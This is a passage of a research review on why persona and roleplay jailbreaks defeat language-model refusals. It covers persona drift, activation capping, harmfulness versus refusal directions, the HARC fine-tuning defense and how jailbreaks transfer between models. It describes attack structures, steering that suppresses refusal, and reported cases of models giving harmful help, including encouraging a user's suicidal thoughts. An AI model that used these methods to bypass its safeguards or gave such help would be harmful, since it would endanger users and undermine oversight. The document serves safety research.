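A model processes the personality description, the jailbreak and the request as one text. The same personality description may therefore reinforce one jailbreak and conflict with another, which would explain why a developer cannot make a model safe by giving it a responsible-sounding personality.

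For a fixed model and attack, the trait has a fairly stable effect. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each trait's description and tested them on Llama-2-13B under the LAA attack. Average attack success rates ranged from 47% for openness to 18% for agreeableness, and the traits ranked in the same order as with the original descriptions. The trait accounted for 74% of the variance in success rate among the 50 paraphrases.

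Wording also mattered, as the paraphrases of each trait's prompt had an average success rate 6 to 17 points higher than the original. The original agreeableness prompt seemed to protect the model, with a rate of 6% compared with 14% in the default setup, but its paraphrases averaged 18%. The experiment also lacks a neutral system prompt of similar length, so some of the changes could come from adding any text at all, as may have happened with the ordinary bio in Yildirim's experiment.

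Ordinary job descriptions can have equally large effects. Park and colleagues randomly chose 15 role prompts from a public collection written by users. LAA's success rate against Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% with a performance engineer role to 64% with a philosophy tutor role, compared with 14% by default. Eleven roles raised the rate and three lowered it.

All 15 roles raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The risky roles often differed between the two models. With a frontend developer prompt, for example, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 6% of the time on the larger model.

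Some personalities are more consistently dangerous than others. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 personalities on about 380 harmful requests without a jailbreak. These included the low end of each trait and personalities based on narcissism and psychopathy. Personalities ranked similarly by danger across four models (ρ between 0.71 and 0.96). With a personality low in conscientiousness, 35% to 47% of answers were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for Llama-3.1-8B without a personality.

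This result is compatible with Park and colleagues' conclusion, because they described only the high end of each trait. Describing a character as careless or manipulative bears on whether it would help with something harmful, while describing it as sociable does not. How researchers induce the personality also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable character gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described it, and 82% of the time when Li and colleagues instead added the corresponding directions to the model's activations.

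A persona can also make a model more careful than it is by default. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for JailbreakBench attacks from 53% to 71%. Such a prompt may also make a model refuse more harmless requests, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that instructions stressing refusal mainly lowered the refusal threshold.

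### Position along a refusal axis

Park and colleagues then tested whether Llama-2-13B's activations just before it began to answer predicted which attacks would succeed. They used the 50 requests in the default setup and with each of the five personalities, for a total of 300 cases, and trained a probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The probe's weights define an axis, and each case has a position along it.

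On cases held out of training, the probe ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one about 97% of the time. Each setup's average position also correlated strongly with its success rate (r = 0.94). Park and colleagues call this a *refusal-related axis*. It differs from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction because every request here was harmful.

The correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because any probe that can recognize successful attacks will tend to give higher average positions to setups with more successes. The same 50 requests also appeared in every setup, so the probe may partly have learned which requests were easiest to get answered.

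A better control used the 15 job descriptions, which the probe had not seen in training. The probe still ranked a successful attack above a failed one 89% of the time, but the correlation between average position and success rate fell to 0.61. A probe trained on the job descriptions reached 94% and 0.85. Part of what the original probe had learned was therefore specific to the personality prompts. The results were similar in early, middle and late layers and in Llama-2-7B. Paraphrases of the same description clustered along the axis.

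All this evidence is correlational. Park and colleagues did not move activations along the axis to see whether the outcome changed, so position on the axis could reflect some other process that determines whether an attack succeeds.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, did intervene on a persona, though one more closely related to refusal. They derived a direction from prompts that made a model compliant and added it to the activations at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. However, only 42% of the model's answers bypassed the refusal, and 56% were degenerate.

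Removing the compliant direction at the layer where the researchers had added it restored refusals to 97%, but this mostly undid the addition. A more informative test removed it two layers later, which restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction there left them at 2%. A persona direction can therefore suppress refusal in this model, but the experiment does not show that an irrelevant personality in a system prompt works the same way.

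### How researchers find the Assistant Axis

A model without a personality prompt still plays a character, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured distance from that default in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from consultant and judge to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions meant to bring out a character's attitudes, which gave 1,200 answers. A second model checked whether each answer really took on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that did, obtaining one vector per role, and calculated another vector for the model's default behavior. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference

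v = mean(default assistant) − mean(roles)

Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without using the default vector. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and evaluators and consultants lay at the other, near the default assistant. At the models' middle layers, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

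The axis seems to exist before safety training. A version of Gemma without that training had a nearly identical main direction. When the researchers moved two such models toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves in terms of supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Later training may therefore have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters the model had already learned from text.

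### How conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing help. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, especially when users showed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. The researchers call this *persona drift*.

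The user's latest message explained much of the model's position on the axis (53% to 77% of the variance), which suggests that the model does not simply slide gradually. The message explained little of the change from the previous reply. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, the latest message also had a strong immediate effect. A practical question can also bring a model back to its usual range. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations had returned it to its usual range, it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

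Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default predicts harm by having a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then asking it a harmful question. The farther the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

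### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift. *Activation capping* changes an activation h only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ = 4, an activation with a component of 1 along v gets 3v added, which raises the component to 4. An activation with a component of 6 stays unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role data, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

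They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt assigning the model a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Applied to that 65% to 89% range, this reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%, still many times higher than for the questions alone.

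Performance did not fall on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers had chosen the layers and threshold for good results on these benchmarks, so new tests might show a drop. None of the four benchmarks measured how often the model refused harmless requests.

Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with others. This was one selected case, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that the new replies were ideal.

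### Whether safety belongs to a default character

Lu and colleagues describe models as only loosely tethered to the assistant persona. Safety may therefore depend on this persona and weaken as the model moves away from it. Two findings support part of this view. Capping, which holds a model near the default persona, made it safer, and answers from the assistant end of the axis were rarely harmful.

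In Park and colleagues' experiment, some personalities raised the success rate of attacks and others lowered it, and the rises and falls nearly canceled out. This suggests that leaving the default doesn't weaken safety in general, since most personalities should then have raised the rate. The job descriptions usually did raise it, but those results come from only two Llama 2 models and one attack.

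Measurements inside the models also suggest that refusal and the assistant character are partly separate. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06). This fits Lu and colleagues' steering experiments, in which moving a model toward the assistant end of the axis increased refusals only slightly, and the model more often engaged with the question and redirected it toward a harmless answer.

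A persona doesn't fully replace the assistant either. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine Gemma-3-4B and found that its roleplay personas kept many of the assistant's features and added others, whereas characters in stories the model wrote lacked these shared features. A model playing a teacher may therefore retain much of its usual caution. The default character also varies between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the English assistant direction and those of languages with plentiful training text, but only 0.71 for languages with little.

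The evidence best supports the view that developers have trained and tested a model's default character more thoroughly than other characters. When a system prompt assigns a different character, the model's behavior is less predictable, and whether it becomes more dangerous depends on the character, the request and the attack.

### Newer and larger models

Park and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues tested larger models, but no frontier models, and all without step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues included the newer Qwen3.5 models, which were still vulnerable to personality prompts. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models gave unsafe answers in 15% and 18% of cases with such prompts, so reasoning does not remove the problem.

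As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Park and colleagues' experiment on the leading proprietary models. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did test 23 recent models for persona drift, using a long coding session and filler text of the same length. After the real session, 17 models sounded noticeably less like a standard assistant. For example, a model might name Python as its favorite programming language instead of saying that it had no preferences. The shift often appeared early rather than growing with the session. This change in manner does not by itself show that a model is unsafe.

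*History Anchors* (2026) measured unsafe decisions directly, though without assigning a personality. The experiment gave recent frontier models a history of unsafe actions and then a choice of four actions in each of 100 scenarios. The models chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time when one sentence added to the system prompt instructed them to stay consistent with that history. Some often did so even without that sentence, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which chose an unsafe action in 76% of the scenarios.

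## Roleplay in which models recognize harm and answer anyway

Many jailbreaks give a model a character to play and place a harmful request inside a fictional scene. The model may answer because the fiction keeps it from recognizing the harm, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers have examined models' activations to distinguish the two explanations. In the small open models they have tested, the evidence favors the second explanation for roleplay, though other kinds of jailbreak seem to work differently.

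### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when they deleted the marker tokens that follow the user's message, even though the requests had not changed. This suggested that a model might assess the request at one point and settle on a refusal slightly later. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer.

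Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying exceptions that occurred without jailbreaks: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the model represented the harmful exceptions similarly to other harmful requests, and the harmless exceptions similarly to other harmless ones. Just before the response, the grouping depended on whether the model would answer or refuse, so a harmful request that it was about to answer resembled the harmless ones it answered.

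The model might have misjudged these requests by the later position, in which case both positions would represent harm. To test this, the researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the answer. In Llama 2, the two were almost at right angles (cosine similarity of about 0.1). Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

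For a request about making a cake, the model usually replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. For a request about making a bomb, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No". The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's assessment in both cases, while the refusal direction pushed toward "No" whether or not that was correct.

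A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction is named for its function, which is to produce words that express refusal in a given context. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, but it doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or only a tendency to use negative words.

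With jailbreak prompts, activations just before the answer generally moved toward those for requests the model answers. For some types of jailbreak, however, activations at the end of the request still indicated that it was harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed this harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. They report that it was 75% accurate on persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify harmful content. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a later detector of this kind that outperformed open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. These results warrant some caution because the probes that Wang and colleagues tested had partly learned the phrasing of harmful datasets. A better test would use harmful and harmless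 requests with the same phrasing.

### Benign twins and the projection score

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared harmful requests with benign ones. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a benign counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but without the harmful goal. They then put both requests into four roleplay templates, each with a persona, a scenario that presents the request as part of a story, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions.

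The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without roleplay, the models refused 41% to 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, they refused 0% to 10.4%, averaged over the templates. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which may explain part of the drop. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its results followed the same pattern.

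To find out what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of the request and, separately, over the assistant-start tokens. At each position they subtracted the average for the benign twins from the average for the harmful requests. Let r be this contrast without roleplay and δ the contrast with roleplay. The projection score is

ρ(δ|r) = ⟨δ,r⟩ / ‖r‖²

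Here ⟨δ,r⟩ is the dot product of δ and r, and ‖r‖² is the squared length of r. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

Suppose r is (3, 4) at both positions, so ‖r‖² = 25. If roleplay changes the contrast at the request to (4, 2), the score there is (12 + 8) / 25 = 0.8. If it changes the contrast at the assistant start to (1, 0), the score there is 3 / 25 = 0.12. This second contrast is a fifth as long as r, and its cosine similarity with r is 0.6. The score is the product of these two numbers, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it can fall because the contrast shrinks, changes direction, or both.

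The table shows the scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. "Lost" covers requests that the model refused only without roleplay, and "kept" covers those it refused both with and without it.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
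| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Where roleplay removed the refusal, at least three quarters of the contrast remained at the request, but only 7% to 14% remained at the assistant start. On HarmBench, 79% to 88% remained at the request and 9% to 25% at the assistant start. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*. Most of the contrast at the assistant start disappeared even when the model still refused, so kept and removed refusals differ in how much the contrast weakened. That difference persisted when the researchers used a common reference contrast for both groups and excluded templates with few kept refusals. Qwen3 has no scores for kept refusals because it never refused under roleplay.

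Stability at the request is expected when the suffix comes after it, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. A small contrast at the assistant start is also partly expected if the model is about to answer both the harmful request and its twin. The scores alone therefore cannot show that the weaker contrast causes the model to answer.

### How the components combine

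The researchers also switched the persona, scenario and suffix on and off in all eight combinations. The table averages the results over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four templates. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor harmful help.

| Components present | Gave harmful help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
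| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each component had a small effect alone and a much larger one in combination. Adding the persona to a plain request raised the rate of harmful help by less than 4 percentage points, while adding it to one that already included a scenario raised the rate by 31 points. Park and colleagues similarly found that the effect of a personality prompt depended on the attack it was used with.

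Under the threshold model described earlier, some interaction of this kind would appear even if each component moved the model toward answering by a fixed amount. The scenario and the suffix each lower z for the refusal rate by about 0.4. If those shifts added up, the refusal rate with both would be about 48%, but it was 23.7%. The paper does not make this calculation, which is rough because it uses averages over quite different models, but the result suggests that the components reinforce each other.

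The automated judges marked 16% of responses across all four models as uncertain, and they had classed most of these as harmful help. In the worst case, relabeling these responses could reverse the sign of the interaction between scenario and suffix, but adding either one to the other would still increase harmful help.

A drop in refusals also did not always bring an equal rise in harmful help. Combining a persona with a scenario led to nearly the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with a suffix, but harmful help differed by 15 points.

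### Reversing the internal change

To test whether the weaker contrast at the assistant start matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, r − δ, which is (2, 4) in the numerical example, to the activations there while the model processed a harmful roleplay prompt. With the best settings, refusals rose to 100% for some templates in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. These figures are optimistic because the researchers calculated r − δ from the same requests they tested it on and searched many layers and strengths. In Qwen3, the best settings restored nearly all refusals on AdvBench with two templates and almost none with a third.

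In a second experiment, the researchers used separate requests and moved the assistant-start activations from their average with the scenario toward their average without it. The prompt still contained both the scenario and the suffix. They made the same change for the benign twins.

| Model | Change in harmful help (points) | Change in refusals of harmful requests (points) | Benign twins refused, before and after |
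|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | 0.4% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | 1.2% → 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | 0.0% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | 0.0% → 0.3% |

Changing the activations at the start of the assistant turn clearly influences refusal. But in Gemma, refusals of benign twins rose even more than refusals of harmful requests, so the model refused nearly everything. The two Qwen models stayed more selective, but the change restored fewer of their refusals.

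A more targeted experiment in Llama had better results. The researchers worked with three *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. For each request, they replaced these heads' outputs at the assistant start with the outputs the same heads had produced without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points and refusals rose by 62.8, while refusals of the benign twins rose by only 0.4. Benign refusals probably rose so little because each request received its own outputs from the version without the scenario, whereas the previous experiment added the same vector to every prompt. A benign twin therefore got outputs from a prompt that the model would usually have answered.

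The benign result is weak evidence that the change preserves usefulness, because even before the change the judge found only 14.3% of the answers to benign twins useful and 57.4% repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The researchers fixed their choice of heads before this test, but most of the test requests had already appeared in their earlier analyses. The method also needs a version of the prompt without the scenario, which a developer facing an unfamiliar jailbreak would not have.

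### Other attacks suppress other signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three jailbreaks from different families. The table shows the results from a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model began to answer.

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present |
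| Putting the request into code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack fits the account of Chowdhury and colleagues. The rewriting attack shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its rewritten requests resemble educational questions. It is also a problem for the general claim in *HARC* that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins, because the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway. Either the signal was too weak or something else decides the outcome in such cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, both signals remained moderate to high under the persona and rewriting attacks, so the pattern also depends on the model.

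Chua and colleagues then measured the harmfulness signal over the first 32 tokens of the answers. It was about as strong under the persona and rewriting attacks as in ordinary harmful answers, and weaker but still present under the code attack. The model can thus register harm in its own output after failing to register it in the request, as *Any-Depth Alignment* also found. Without further training, the model usually registers the harm too late to stop the answer.

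### Training the signals to appear together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model so that both signals become active on harmful prompts. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the minimum strength that training demands. If m were 0.5 and a persona prompt had p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4. Training can reduce it only by strengthening the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the method penalizes any positive value of either signal. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms keep ordinary answers close to those of the original model and train it to write refusals.

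The two directions became much more similar in the trained layers, although the formula does not directly tie one signal to the other. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless examples. Attack success is averaged over four jailbreaks, and the last two columns show refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot |
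|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Counting each failed attack as a refusal gives a rough estimate of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones (d') and of its threshold for refusing (c). With XSTest as the harmless set, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's d' only from 1.4 to 1.7, while c fell from 0.5 to −0.1. With HARC, d' rose to 3.1 and c fell to 0.2. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly made the model refuse more readily, while HARC mostly helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary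 fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves the original model's answers. Only the harmful requests were jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how the trained models treat harmless roleplay.

HARC cut the success rate of an attack that uses fictional scenarios from 24.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% in Qwen. It helped much less against the code attack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. This fits the measurements, because HARC strengthens an existing harmfulness signal and the code attack leaves little of one. The gain was larger in Llama-3.1-70B, where the code attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

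Someone with access to the weights could also remove the training's protection with only about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around HARC.

### What recognition shows about a model's values

Roleplay is not strong evidence against robust values if they require only that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the evidence is much less favorable if the model must also act on that distinction. Three components of ordinary text were enough to cut the average refusal rate from 78% to 4%, although most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, as measured at the request, remained. Chatbots that offer a hotline number and still complete a dangerous task show a similar gap between recognizing harm and acting on it in their written answers.

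But these measurements show "recognition" only in a narrow sense. A harmful request and its benign twin contain different words, so their activations would differ even if the model treated the harmful one as acceptable because of the fictional setting. A novelist's question about poison and a poisoner's question may both produce a harmfulness signal. The difference in activations that remains during roleplay shows that the model still represents the difference in content, but it doesn't show that the model predicts its answer will cause harm.

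The reasoning that models write before answering provides more direct evidence. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin et al., 2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, reports that models sometimes complied with harmful roleplay requests even when their reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Turning reasoning on also does not reliably prevent harmful answers. Qwen3 gave harmful help on 91.6% of the AdvBench roleplay prompts with reasoning on, compared with 97.4% with it off. A further test would be to ask Zhao and colleagues' question about harm within the roleplay. If a model replied that the request could cause harm and then carried it out, that would be much stronger evidence that models can recognize harm without refusing.

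The distinction between recognizing harm and refusing also matters when a model's caution depends on a cue. A user's disclosure of depression might make a model see more danger in a request, but this would not protect the user if roleplay weakened the link between recognizing danger and refusing. Because DeepSeek 3.2's weights are public, researchers could measure its internal signals for harm and refusal to find out whether the jailbreak in Yildirim's experiment kept the model from recognizing the harm or only stopped it from refusing.

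## Jailbreaks that carry over from one model to another

Many jailbreaks also work on models other than the ones they were developed on. If a jailbreak exploited only an accidental flaw in one model's training, such as a gap in its refusal examples, other models should usually resist it. Failures that many models share need a shared cause. That cause may still be superficial, because developers train on overlapping web text, write similar refusal examples and sometimes train one model on another's answers, so different models can end up with the same accidental flaw.

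Researchers use *transfer* to mean several things. In transfer between models, a prompt that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks another. In transfer between attacks, findings about one type of jailbreak help to predict or prevent a different type. In transfer from ordinary to adversarial conditions, a model that handles plain requests carefully stays careful under attack. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a roleplay prompt might work on every model even if resistance to it would not predict resistance to an encoded request.

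### Twenty models and 33 jailbreaks

The most direct study of transfer between models is *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), by Rico Angell and colleagues. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, which produced about 10,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. A jailbreak prompt's *strength* against a model is based on the scores of the model's ten answers to it.

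The repeated sampling mattered because the same prompt often produced very different results. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1. A test that sampled only one answer per prompt could easily count such a prompt as a failure on one model and a success on another by chance.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers used only harmless instructions. Angell (2026) explained the method in a talk. Each model read about 10,000 instructions, and the researchers recorded its activation at the last token, in a middle or later layer. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they place the same instructions near one another:

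similarity = average of (neighbors shared by both models / 100)

If 28 of an instruction's 100 neighbors in one model are also among its 100 neighbors in the other, that instruction contributes 0.28. Two unrelated lists of 100 from 10,000 instructions would share about one entry, for a similarity of 0.01. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. The method works for models with different numbers of dimensions or different vocabularies because it doesn't compare activations directly.

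Jailbreaks transferred more often when they were strong against the first model and when the two models were similar. Angell described the link between similarity and transfer as loose across all 20 models and tighter among those with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, but some less similar pairs also shared many failures.

Models from the same family were more similar, but they also share training data and sometimes learn from one another's outputs. The correlation alone can't show whether similar activations cause shared failures or similar training causes both. A listener at the talk also objected that a model may represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond quite differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for predicting jailbreaks, so a correlation found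 with them is stronger evidence, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

### Making two models more alike

The researchers then made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used three pairs of models, each with a "student" and a larger "teacher" from another family. They trained each student on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions and the student's own refusals of harmful requests, with about ten harmless examples for each refusal. The researchers gave the teachers no harmful requests during this process.

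| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B |

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with Gemma and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. The researchers then measured how often existing jailbreak prompts that were strong against the student also worked on the teacher. This rate rose in all three pairs, though only slightly in the smaller models. They also created new attacks against each student before and after the training. Those made against the trained students worked more often on the teachers, with relative gains of around 50% or more in the larger pairs.

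The result for existing prompts is hard to interpret because training changed the student but not the teacher. Suppose 100 prompts are strong against the student and 30 of them also work on the teacher, so transfer is 30%. If training makes the student resist 40 prompts that never worked on the teacher, transfer rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%, although the teacher is no easier to jailbreak. Something like this happened with one well-known roleplay jailbreak, which was very strong against Qwen2.5 7B and weak against Llama 3.1 8B, but mostly stopped working on Qwen after Qwen was trained on Llama's answers. The new attacks are better evidence because more of them succeeded against the teacher.

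Training on a teacher's answers also changes much about the student besides its activations, including its writing style and answering habits. The similarity between the two models' activations rose early in training and then leveled off, while jailbreak transfer did not follow the same curve. The experiment shows that a model trained on another's ordinary answers comes to share weaknesses with it, but not that similar activations are the cause.

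### Attacks that do not carry over

Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers, which encode or distort the request. Their broad persona category includes prompts that appeal to expert authority or an educational purpose. They suggest that persona prompts rely on concepts all the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

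A cipher can also fail because the model doesn't understand it. In Angell's example, a request for malicious software had its vowels removed. The model took this as a request to control another computer and explained an ordinary remote login tool. A test of transfer counts this as resistance, although no safeguard was involved.

Even the roleplay jailbreak, a persona prompt that worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B, was highly effective against only three to six of the 20 models.

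Nonsense suffixes, strings of meaningless text added after a harmful request, also transfer inconsistently. Robey, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) say they often transfer to prompts and models they weren't designed for. But a reader of the forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* pointed out that such suffixes had succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B, compared with more than 95% in an earlier paper. The researchers replied that they had reused existing suffixes and relied too much on the claim that these transfer. Suffixes made for that model and those requests worked about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

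An attack can exploit a weakness that exists in only one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) jailbroke language models by manipulating their internal representations instead of their input text, and these attacks did not work on other models. The published version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this result to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images rarely transfer. Text reaches different models in a broadly common form, but each model converts images into activations in its own way. Attacks on representations could transfer between models whose internal geometry was sufficiently aligned. Models therefore also share some weaknesses, and written jailbreaks are the kind most likely to exploit them.

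### From one type of jailbreak to another

Two jailbreaks that both work on many models may still work for different reasons. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested for a common mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They calculated a *jailbreak vector*, the average difference between a model's activations for harmful requests with and without a given type of jailbreak. They then subtracted this vector from the activations while the model answered requests that used a different type.

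The test cases were jailbreaks that had all succeeded. Subtracting a vector derived from another type of jailbreak cut their success rate to less than 14% on average. Subtracting a random vector left it at 57% to 71%, so simply disturbing the activations explains a considerable part of the drop, but far from all of it. The four models are now old, and we can infer little from the original experiments about how a current assistant would respond.

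Subtracting a jailbreak vector could work even if the jailbreaks had different causes. If the vector points roughly away from refusal, subtracting it pushes the model toward refusing, whatever had stopped it before. The result is therefore better evidence that the jailbreaks share a last step than that they share a cause.

The same study measured the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, and the results also suggest that jailbreaks work in different ways. Effective jailbreaks often weakened this signal, but the size of the drop varied by jailbreak type and did not reliably track how well a jailbreak worked. In the version published in March 2026, Ball and colleagues still say only that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

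*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found a similar common direction in an experiment with images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads both images and text. Adding a jailbreak direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the harmful requests it had originally refused, depending on how strongly the direction was added. Directions calculated from one category of harm, such as financial harm, also worked as a defense for the other four categories. But the experiment varied the topic and dataset more than the method of attack, so it does not establish whether unrelated jailbreaks share a mechanism.

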